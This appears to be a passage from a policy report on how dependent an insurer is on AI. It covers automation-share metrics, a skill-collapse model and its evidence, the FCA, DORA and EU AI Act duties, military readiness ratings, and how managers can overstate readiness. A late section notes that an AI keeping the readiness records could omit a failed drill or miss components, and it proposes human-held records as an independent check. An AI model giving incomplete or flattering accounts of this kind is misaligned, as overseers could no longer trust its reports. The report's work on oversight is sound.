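The warning starts at 0.80. Suppose a claim takes people 6 minutes for intake, 2 minutes for the fraud check and 32 minutes for assessment. Automating only the assessment gives 32 ÷ 40, or 0.80, which triggers the warning. Automating only the other two tasks gives 0.20. Weighting by time is better than counting tasks, which would rank these two cases the other way around.

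The weights need a baseline too, so the insurer should keep using the time people needed before automation. If it replaced the 32 minutes with the one minute its AI takes, the share would fall from 0.80 to 0.11 because the AI is fast.

The automated share of a process can differ from the share an organization can no longer run by hand, although *When Not to Automate* treats them as the same. A team that practices every week might be able to run a fully automated process by hand, while another team might be unable to run one that is half automated.

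#### Yearly drift

The protocol projects four risk scores one, three and five years ahead by adding a fixed amount each year. It also combines them into an index.

| Risk score | Yearly change | Reason for the change | Weight in the index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost expert knowledge | +0.03 | People see fewer unusual cases | 0.30 |
| Lost resilience | −0.02 | AI becomes more reliable | 0.25 |
| Regulatory exposure | +0.05 | More rules require human oversight | 0.30 |
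| Lost trust | 0 | Reputation changes slowly | 0.15 |

Experts also chose these rates, and the lab's software doesn't yet calculate the projections. The resilience rate lowers the score by 0.10 over five years, exactly as much as losing the manual backup raises it. An insurer that lets its only manual procedure lapse this year would therefore have the same projected score in year five as it has today. The paper's case for the downward drift rests partly on firms actively maintaining their fallbacks, so a firm that doesn't maintain them shouldn't use that rate.

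A role that scores 0.78 today stays with people, but with the drift its projected score in five years is 0.68. Under the protocol, the firm would then reconsider automating the role, even if nobody had tested whether the AI had become more reliable.

### A model in which skill collapses

Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, model how people's skill changes as they hand more work to AI. Their two equations are:

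dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

dD/dt = γ(K − H)(1 − D)D + δD(1 − D)D̄

H is human skill, D is the share of work that people delegate, and K is the AI's capability, all on a scale from 0 to 1. In the first equation, people learn at rate α from the work they still do and forget at rate β as they delegate. Setting ε to 0.01 lets people with no skill start learning again. In the second equation, people delegate more when the AI is better than they are, at a rate set by γ, and when others delegate. D̄ is the average delegation in the population, and δ is the strength of social pressure.

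Holding D fixed and ignoring ε shows where skill settles:

H = 1 − βD ÷ (α(1 − D))

With the paper's standard rates, α = 0.05 and β = 0.03, people who delegate 30% of their work settle at a skill of 0.74, those who delegate 50% settle at 0.40, and those who delegate 62.5% reach zero. This is dangerous because, under the second equation, losing skill widens the gap between people and the AI, which leads them to delegate even more.

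#### The threshold and the benefit of practice

Park and colleagues simulated 100 people over 200 time steps. Average skill stayed above 0.80 when the AI's capability was below 0.80. It fell to 0.59 at a capability of 0.85, 0.16 at 0.90 and 0.05 at 0.95. Skill fell most steeply near a capability of 0.85, and with other simulation settings this point ranged from about 0.83 to 0.93.

In the equations alone, skilled people who delegate nothing remain stable until the AI's capability reaches 1. The simulation shows an abrupt collapse earlier, at 0.85, because random variation pushes some people into delegating too much, and others follow.

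In the best-known policy result, from a simulation by Park and colleagues, doing 20% of tasks without AI raised final skill from 0.159 to 0.305 when AI capability was 0.90. Park and colleagues describe this as preserving 92% more capability. That figure is correct but flattering, because the simulated people started at about 0.8 and still lost more than 60% of their skill. Their final skill was also well below 0.5, the paper's threshold for resilience, and they had to do 40% of tasks without AI to exceed it. An insurer that introduced one AI-free day a week because of the 92% figure might preserve much less skill than it expected.

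The claim that the loss is practically irreversible is weaker. The paper's supplement estimates that people with no skill would need about 2,000 time steps without AI to get back to 0.5, but solving the first equation with the stated rates gives about 92. People who delegate everything take the same time to fall from 0.8 to 0.05, so in the model, rebuilding a lost skill is slow but not obviously slower than losing it.

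The threshold would also be a poor warning sign. Park and colleagues estimate AI capability by dividing a model's scores on four tests, including medical and bar exams, by experts' scores. The ratio was already 0.86 for GPT-4 in March 2023 and reached 0.96 for GPT-4.1 in April 2025. An insurer using a current model would be past the threshold from the first day, regardless of how well its assessors could work without AI.

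#### Checking the evidence behind it

Park and colleagues set the forgetting rate for each of four skills from one reported loss over one period of time. Such a fit can't fail, because some rate will always reproduce a single number. They acknowledge this, describing the fits as having "zero degrees of freedom". The reported losses also have problems.

| Skill | Loss used in the model | What the original study compared or measured |
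|---|---|---|
| Exams | 17% after 4 sessions | Students who had used GPT-4 with students who hadn't |
| Finding growths in the bowel | 21% after 12 weeks | Doctors' averages for the three months before and after AI arrived |
| Navigation | 30% after 3 years | How GPS use and changes in memory varied together in 13 people |
| Flying | 38% after 20 years | What 18 pilots were thinking about in a simulator |

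The exam result doesn't show that anyone forgot anything. Students who used GPT-4 may simply have learned less than the others during the sessions.

The 21% for colonoscopy matches the Polish study, but the estimate is very uncertain. Sánchez gives a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points for the fall, which corresponds to forgetting rates from about 0.005 to 0.04 a week. The doctors' later average also covers the whole three months, including the first days with AI. If their skill declined steadily over that time, the central estimate should be about 0.04 a week instead of the model's 0.02. The Norwegian trial found no significant lasting loss, but it tested doctors after they had stopped using AI, so it doesn't settle which rate is right.

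*Habitual use of GPS negatively impacts spatial memory during self-guided navigation* (Dahmani and Bohbot, 2020) retested 13 of its 50 original participants after about three years. People who had used GPS more declined more on one part of a virtual maze test (correlation −0.68, confidence interval −0.91 to −0.10). For both parts combined, the correlation was −0.15 and not significant. These correlations show whether heavy users declined more than light users, but they can't be converted into an average loss, such as 30%.

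The flying figure appears to have the wrong source. Park and colleagues cite Casner and Schooler's *Thoughts in flight* (2014), which asked pilots about their thoughts and reported no such failure rate. The figure matches a separate simulator experiment with 16 pilots, in which 6 flew the wrong heading after abandoning a landing. But the rates for other tasks in that experiment ranged from zero to 94% (the share of pilots who came close to a stall when their airspeed readings were false), so the result depends on the task chosen.

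A failure rate depends on the pass mark as well as on skill, so treating it as a measure of lost skill is a mistake. If the pass mark is 15 claims a day and every assessor slows from 16 to 14, their speed falls by an eighth but the failure rate rises from zero to 100%. With an easy pass mark, skill can fall a long way before anyone fails.

In a different test with more data, Park and colleagues fitted the first equation to 102 average mathematics scores from 15 countries between 2003 and 2022, using internet adoption in place of delegation. With three parameters, the equation accounts for about 95% of the variation. But three parameters shared by all countries can't explain why Finland started so far above Indonesia, so the fit presumably gives each country its own starting score.

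The paper chooses between models using the Bayesian information criterion, which penalizes each added parameter and for which lower values are better. The equation gets 521, and two simpler models with separate levels for each country get 541 and 547. Counting 15 starting scores as parameters would raise the equation's value to about 590, above both simpler models.

The school data can't test the threshold because they mostly predate capable AI. Park and colleagues say the threshold is a hypothesis until long-term studies test it. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* also includes a point beyond which institutions can't recover, but it too relies on a simulation, so it adds no independent evidence.

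### Whether more reliable AI makes an organization safer

The two papers imply opposite effects of AI reliability. In the Santander protocol, resilience risk falls each year as AI improves. In the simulation by Park and colleagues, perfectly reliable AI does the most harm to skill. At an AI capability of 0.90, skill ends at 0.127 if the AI never fails and at 0.346 if it is unavailable a quarter of the time, because each failure forces people to practice.

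*Thoughts in flight* provides some indirect support for the second view. Pilots reported thoughts unrelated to the flight 21% of the time when they were meeting their targets and 7% when they were missing them. Casner and Schooler suggested that removing faults from automation might simply lead to more mind wandering. But they measured attention during a single session, not skill lost over years.

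Both papers could be right, because they measure different things. Suppose the insurer's AI fails for ten days once every two years, and people take over after 24 hours and process 600 claims a day. Each failure leaves 14,600 claims waiting, an average of 7,300 a year. A better AI might fail for ten days only once a decade, but by then nobody could take over. Each failure would leave 20,000 claims waiting, but the average would be 2,000 a year.

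The insurer's average loss has fallen by almost three quarters, but its worst case has grown by more than a third. An impact tolerance limits how bad a single disruption can be, so an insurer that takes its tolerance seriously should care more about the worst case than the average. A falling resilience score could hide the growth in the worst case.

To settle how reliability affects skill, researchers would need to follow teams whose AI is available for different shares of the time. They would test the same people on comparable work without AI before, during and after the period of AI use, alongside a group that never used it. If skill fell faster in teams with more reliable AI, the Santander drift would need to change. Tests before and after several AI upgrades could also show whether skill declines smoothly or suddenly collapses. Separately, organizations would have to record how often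 outages happened, how long each one lasted and how much work it left undone.

The insurer could run part of this study itself by randomly dividing its 30 practiced assessors into three groups. One group would do only the 20 unaided claims a quarter that the recency rule requires, while the other two would do a tenth and a fifth of their work without AI. Quarterly tests on unseen claims would show within a year or two whether the extra practice was worthwhile. Ten people per group is too few to detect a small benefit, but a near doubling of skill should be obvious.

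### One index or separate measures

A single index, such as an average of three of the insurer's measures, is easy to chart, but it can stay flat while an important measure gets worse.

| Measure | Year one | Year five |
|---|---|---|
| Share of original functions with tested procedures | 20% | 15% |
| Coverage in claims assessment | 60% | 40% |
| Share of steps in the claims path that survive losing all AI | 50% | 75% |
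| Average | 43% | 43% |

The insurer has kept a rules engine that can handle intake without AI, which is an improvement. But it now has only 16 available assessors for 40 positions, down from 24. The average is unchanged because the improvement at intake offsets the loss of assessors, but that wouldn't help anyone waiting for a claim.

The index in *When Not to Automate* has a similar problem over time. With the standard drift rates, it rises by 0.019 a year, and new regulation accounts for 0.015 of that, so a manager tracking the index would mostly see the effect of changes in the law. The fall in resilience risk cancels more than half of the rise from lost knowledge.

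There is still a good argument for an index. A role that scores 0.65 on all four risks is in poor shape overall, yet it passes every separate limit of 0.70. The protocol catches such a role by applying a stricter limit of 0.60 to the index after the separate checks. The insurer could likewise use an index to raise an extra warning, but never to cancel one from a separate measure.

The separate warnings should start at the levels where consequences begin. Coverage below 100% means the insurer can't maintain its minimum, and a changeover longer than 24 hours uses up the margin within its 48-hour impact tolerance. These limits are easier to justify than 0.70 or 0.85, and using them doesn't require agreement on weights.

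The insurer also needs earlier warnings, since training replacements may take months once coverage drops below 100%. A rising error rate on unaided claims would be one. Park and colleagues suggest looking for signs that precede sudden changes in other complex systems, such as greater variation and slower recovery. In a claims department, that could mean a widening gap between the best and worst assessors, or lapsed assessors taking longer each year to requalify. Nobody has shown that these signs predict a collapse in skill, but an increase in requalification time from one week to three is a problem even if no collapse follows.

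## Reporting the figures and checking them

The measures are most useful if someone other than the managers responsible for them can see and check the figures. No regulator appears to collect the four measures, so an insurer that wanted to report them would have to include them in documents it already prepares under other rules. Shelby argues that Britain's operational resilience rules and the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) cover AI like any other technology, so supervisors could probably ask for the figures without a new law.

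### Duties that could carry the measures

Britain's mapping rules cover both the people and the technology behind each important service. The FCA's test scenarios for firms include the absence of key people and "loss or reduced provision of technology underpinning the delivery of important business services". Losing all AI fits the second scenario. These duties have applied in full since March 31, 2025, under the FCA's *SYSC TP 10 Operational resilience*.

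Each firm writes up its results in a self-assessment, which The Investment Association (2022), a trade body for fund managers, describes as the main way for firms to show regulators that they comply. The self-assessment covers the tolerances and the reasons for them, the tests, and any known weaknesses. The board approves it, and the FCA can ask to see it. All four measures would fit in this document. But the firm decides whether to test on paper, in a simulation or on live systems, and it must test after important changes but otherwise only "on a regular basis".

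DORA, which has applied since January 2025, sets a firmer schedule. Its text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, requires firms to test their technology continuity plans at least once a year. All but the smallest must also have independent people, from inside or outside the firm, carry out their resilience tests. A supplementary regulation on EUR-Lex requires continuity tests to be "designed to challenge the assumptions on which the business continuity plans are based". The tests must check that staff can respond, and the scenarios must include a function whose quality becomes unacceptable, which would cover a claims model that keeps proposing the wrong sums. The tests must also show that critical functions can run "for a sufficient period of time", but that wording concerns a switch to backup technology, so an insurer could satisfy it by replacing one AI with another.

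The most promising place to report the figures is under the same regulation, which requires a firm's report on its technology risks to describe its dependence on its systems, or what their "total loss or severe degradation" would mean for critical functions. Time to manual operation and coverage would provide that information.

The EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be designed so that people can oversee them, according to the European Commission's *Article 14*. These people must be able to decide "not to use the high-risk AI system" and to interrupt it so that it halts "in a safe state", in the wording reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. An insurer with a working stop button and no human assessors could meet these requirements. The Act's high-risk list includes credit assessment and the pricing of life and health insurance, but not claims assessment.

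These oversight duties don't apply yet. According to the National Law Review, an amendment in force since July 27, 2026 moved the start date for stand-alone high-risk systems from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) confirms that other high-risk deadlines move to 2028, and Shelby gives August 2028 as the date for AI built into regulated products.

None of these laws requires a firm to switch off its AI and have people do the work, to count the people who still could, or to publish the result. Shelby also points out that the teams responsible for AI governance and for resilience rarely share a register. The governance team could therefore approve the oversight of the claims model without the resilience team asking who would do the model's work if it stopped.

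### Lessons from military readiness ratings

The US military has rated the readiness of its units for more than half a century. Under the traditional system, a unit gets a level from 1 (best) to 4 in each of four areas: personnel, equipment on hand, equipment condition, and training. The overall rating is the worst of the four, although the commander can raise or lower it with an explanation.

Most of the levels come from counts. A unit with at least 90% of the people it needs is at level 1 for personnel, and one with less than 70% is at level 4. For years, the Army rated training by the number of days a unit would need to become fully trained. Up to 14 days meant level 1, and more than 42 meant level 4.

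By these rules, the insurer's claims department would be at level 4 for personnel because its coverage is 60%. Its tools are in good order, so it would get level 1 for both kinds of equipment. It could retrain enough people to reach its minimum in three weeks, which is level 2 for training. The overall rating would be 4, whereas an average would give 2 and make the department look better prepared than it is.

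The training level was the weakest part of the system because it depended on the commander's own estimate. In the 1990s, GAO criticized this subjectivity and the system's failure to warn early of a decline. That failure is partly due to the wide range each rating covers, since a unit can fall from 100% of its people to 90% and keep the same rating.

Such estimates can be far off, as they were in the 1991 Gulf War. National Guard combat brigades had reported that they would need roughly 40 days of training after mobilization. The Army called up Georgia's 48th Infantry Brigade on November 30, 1990 and declared it ready 90 days later, on February 28, 1991, the day the fighting stopped. GAO concluded that peacetime training hadn't adequately prepared the brigades. The Army may have applied a tougher standard once war was likely, which would explain part of the gap, but that is also a reason to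 distrust estimates made under the easier standard.

The Army has since tightened its training ratings. A unit can now get the top rating for a task only if outsiders evaluate it and enough of its soldiers and leaders take part. The insurer could set the same conditions for its drills. Managers may know that a team is better than its figure indicates, so the insurer could also let them comment on it, as long as the calculated figure stays next to the comment.

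### Incentives to overstate, and how to check

Financial firms have similar incentives. The FCA reviewed firms' self-assessments a year after its deadline, and A&O Shearman's *UK FCA findings from multi-firm review on operational resilience* (2026) summarizes the results. Some firms stated that they could recover from any scenario, but included no evidence that they had tested severe enough ones. Others reported few or no weaknesses, but gave too little information to show whether they had looked properly. The FCA recognizes that many firms would struggle to stay within tolerance after a severe cyberattack or a major outage at a supplier.

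The insurer's managers could improve their figures in at least four ways without making the insurer any readier.

| Shortcut | Effect on the insurer's figures | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Easy drills | The team reaches 600 claims a day by assessing only broken windscreens | An auditor picks the function, the staff and the claims at random |
| Advance notice | Time to manual operation falls from 24 hours to 12.5 because staff and tools are ready | Unannounced drills with an outside observer |
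| Certificates renewed without a test | Coverage rises from 60% to 90% because all 45 certified assessors count as being in practice | Random retests that someone outside the department marks |
| A lower minimum service level | Coverage rises from 60% to 100% if the minimum drops from 600 claims a day to 360 | The board approves any change, and the insurer reports results against both minimums |

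EU regulators already require another kind of test to be secret. The largest financial firms must let testers attack their live systems, usually every three years, under rules that have applied since July 8, 2025, according to Jones Day's *EU Standards for Threat-Led Penetration Testing* (2025). The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025) requires that only a small control team inside the firm know about the test, because other staff would probably be more alert than usual if they knew, which would change the result. These tests simulate attackers rather than a loss of AI, and supervisors can exempt insurers, but they show that a regulator can require secret tests of critical functions.

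Random selection lets an auditor learn a lot from a few repeats. Suppose two of the insurer's eight tested procedures wouldn't work. An auditor who repeats three of the eight drills, chosen at random, has a 64% chance of including at least one of those two procedures. If the insurer doesn't fix them and the auditor draws three again the next year, the chance over the two years is 87%.

Retests of assessors need more care, because good ones sometimes fail. Suppose ten of the 45 certified assessors, chosen at random, each work through 60 old claims. About one of the ten will fail by chance if all 45 are good, and three or four will fail if a third of the 45 are weak. A single failure is weak evidence of a problem, but four failures would happen less than 1% of the time if all 45 were good.

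Lowering the minimum service level is the easiest shortcut to detect if the old minimum is still on file. The FCA requires firms to justify the level of each impact tolerance and to keep every version of that record for at least six years. The insurer could record its minimum service levels in the same document. An auditor would then notice the change from 600 to 360 and could ask what had changed for customers.

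Outside observers also have incentives, since the insurer may be paying them. DORA lets some firms use their own staff for the simulated attacks but requires external testers for every third test, and the authority checks the choice of testers. A supervisor could handle AI-off drills the same way.

How the insurer treats failure may matter as much as any of these checks. If managers lose their bonuses when a drill fails, they will choose easier drills. The EU rules on simulated attacks encourage authorities to keep the officials who manage a test from supervising the same firm while the test runs, partly to support learning. The insurer could likewise penalize missing or altered records but not an honest failure.

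### When AI keeps the records

An insurer that uses AI in most of its functions may also have it keep the dependency register, write the manual procedures and compile the readiness report. This saves work, but the AI then produces the evidence on whether the insurer could manage without it.

The errors can occur without any deception. The insurer estimated that it has about 15 AI components by comparing its register of 12 with a separate search of the logs, which found 10. If the same AI produces both lists, it will probably miss the same components in each. All 10 components from the search might then appear in the register, and the estimate would be 12 ÷ (10 ÷ 10) = 12, which would make the register look complete even though about three components were missing.

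An AI-written procedure can read well and still leave out a step, such as getting the approval code that the payment software requires. A summary of five drills might omit the one that managers stopped early and report four passes out of four instead of four out of five. A second AI could catch some of these errors, but models often make the same mistakes.

If the insurer stops trusting the AI, the register becomes as suspect as the manual procedures the AI drafted. When firms restore backups on their own systems, DORA requires those systems to be physically and logically separate from the original system. The insurer can apply the same principle to its readiness records by having people hold copies that no AI system can change.

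| Record | Who holds it | Independent check |
|---|---|---|
| Dependency register | Operations staff | Follow ten claims by hand from arrival to payment, and compare the register with suppliers' invoices |
| Manual procedures | The team that would use them, on paper | Someone who didn't write the procedure carries it out step by step |
| Drill log, with start time, hourly output and participants | The observer | Compare it with times in the claims database and with payments that left the bank |
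| Certificates and marked claims | The training team | Mark a random sample again without AI |
| Readiness report | A named manager who signs it | Recalculate the main figures from the other four records |

The insurer can let AI draft the report or look for inconsistencies, provided that no figure depends on AI output alone. One person with a spreadsheet could probably do the recalculation in a day, since it covers only 40 functions, 45 certificates and a handful of drills.

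### Publication and confidentiality

Publishing these figures would help customers, since a family choosing home insurance can't otherwise tell which company would still pay claims after losing its AI. It would also let researchers compare insurers and would embarrass any that left a weakness unfixed for years.

But the same figures would help an attacker. If a criminal read that underwriting had 33% coverage, that most of the assessors were away in August, and that one provider supported six critical functions, they would know what to attack and when. DORA addresses a similar risk. It called for a study of a single EU hub for reports of serious technology incidents, and required the study to cover the dangers of concentrating so much sensitive information in one place. Publication also gives organizations more reason to overstate their readiness, because a bad figure could then lose them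 sales.

The insurer can avoid much of the conflict by separating the headline figures from the details. It could publish the share of its functions with tested procedures, the date of the last unannounced drill and the name of the outside observer. A figure of 20% is unflattering, but it doesn't identify the weak functions. The insurer would report coverage by function, single points of failure and drill times to the board and the supervisor. The US military similarly keeps detailed unit ratings secret, while Congress receives regular readiness reports and GAO publishes what it can.

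Supervisors could then release totals for the whole industry. Under DORA, the European authorities already publish an anonymized yearly report on major technology incidents. A supervisor who saw every insurer's confidential figures could also find problems no single insurer can see. If five insurers each counted on the same ten retired assessors, each plan might look sound, but together the plans would count on 50 assessors when there were only ten.

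### Whether reporting would become paperwork

Skeptics can reasonably expect these reports to become one more form to fill in. Global Relay's *Guidance from the FCA on meeting new rules on operational resilience* reports that an earlier FCA review found "limited evidence of the testing of response plans". The 2026 review found similar gaps. Prégent and Grinbaum's *Developing Competency in AI Ethics* (2026) acknowledges the same difficulty in AI ethics, where critics say checklists encourage a "tick-box" approach in which people believe that answering every question means they have met the requirement.

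Requiring more than people have time to do can make honest reporting impossible. Leonard Wong and Stephen Gerras of the US Army War College described in 2015 how officers routinely certified training that their units hadn't completed. Wong had earlier found that company commanders had to fit 297 days of required training into 256 available days. An insurer that had to run live drills of all 40 functions every quarter would probably also certify drills it hadn't completed.

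Auditors can check performance in a way that they can't check a statement of policy. If the team reports that it assessed 600 claims on each of two days, auditors can compare that figure with the claims database and bank payments, which are hard to fake. This is a reason to prefer a short report based on a few observed drills to a long one in which managers describe their preparations. The FCA could ask for a single page with the date, the output, the error rate and the observer's signature.

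Observation is less useful for checking the dependency register, because observers can't watch a dependency that nobody has found. Auditors should therefore spend more time tracing claims than reading drill reports.
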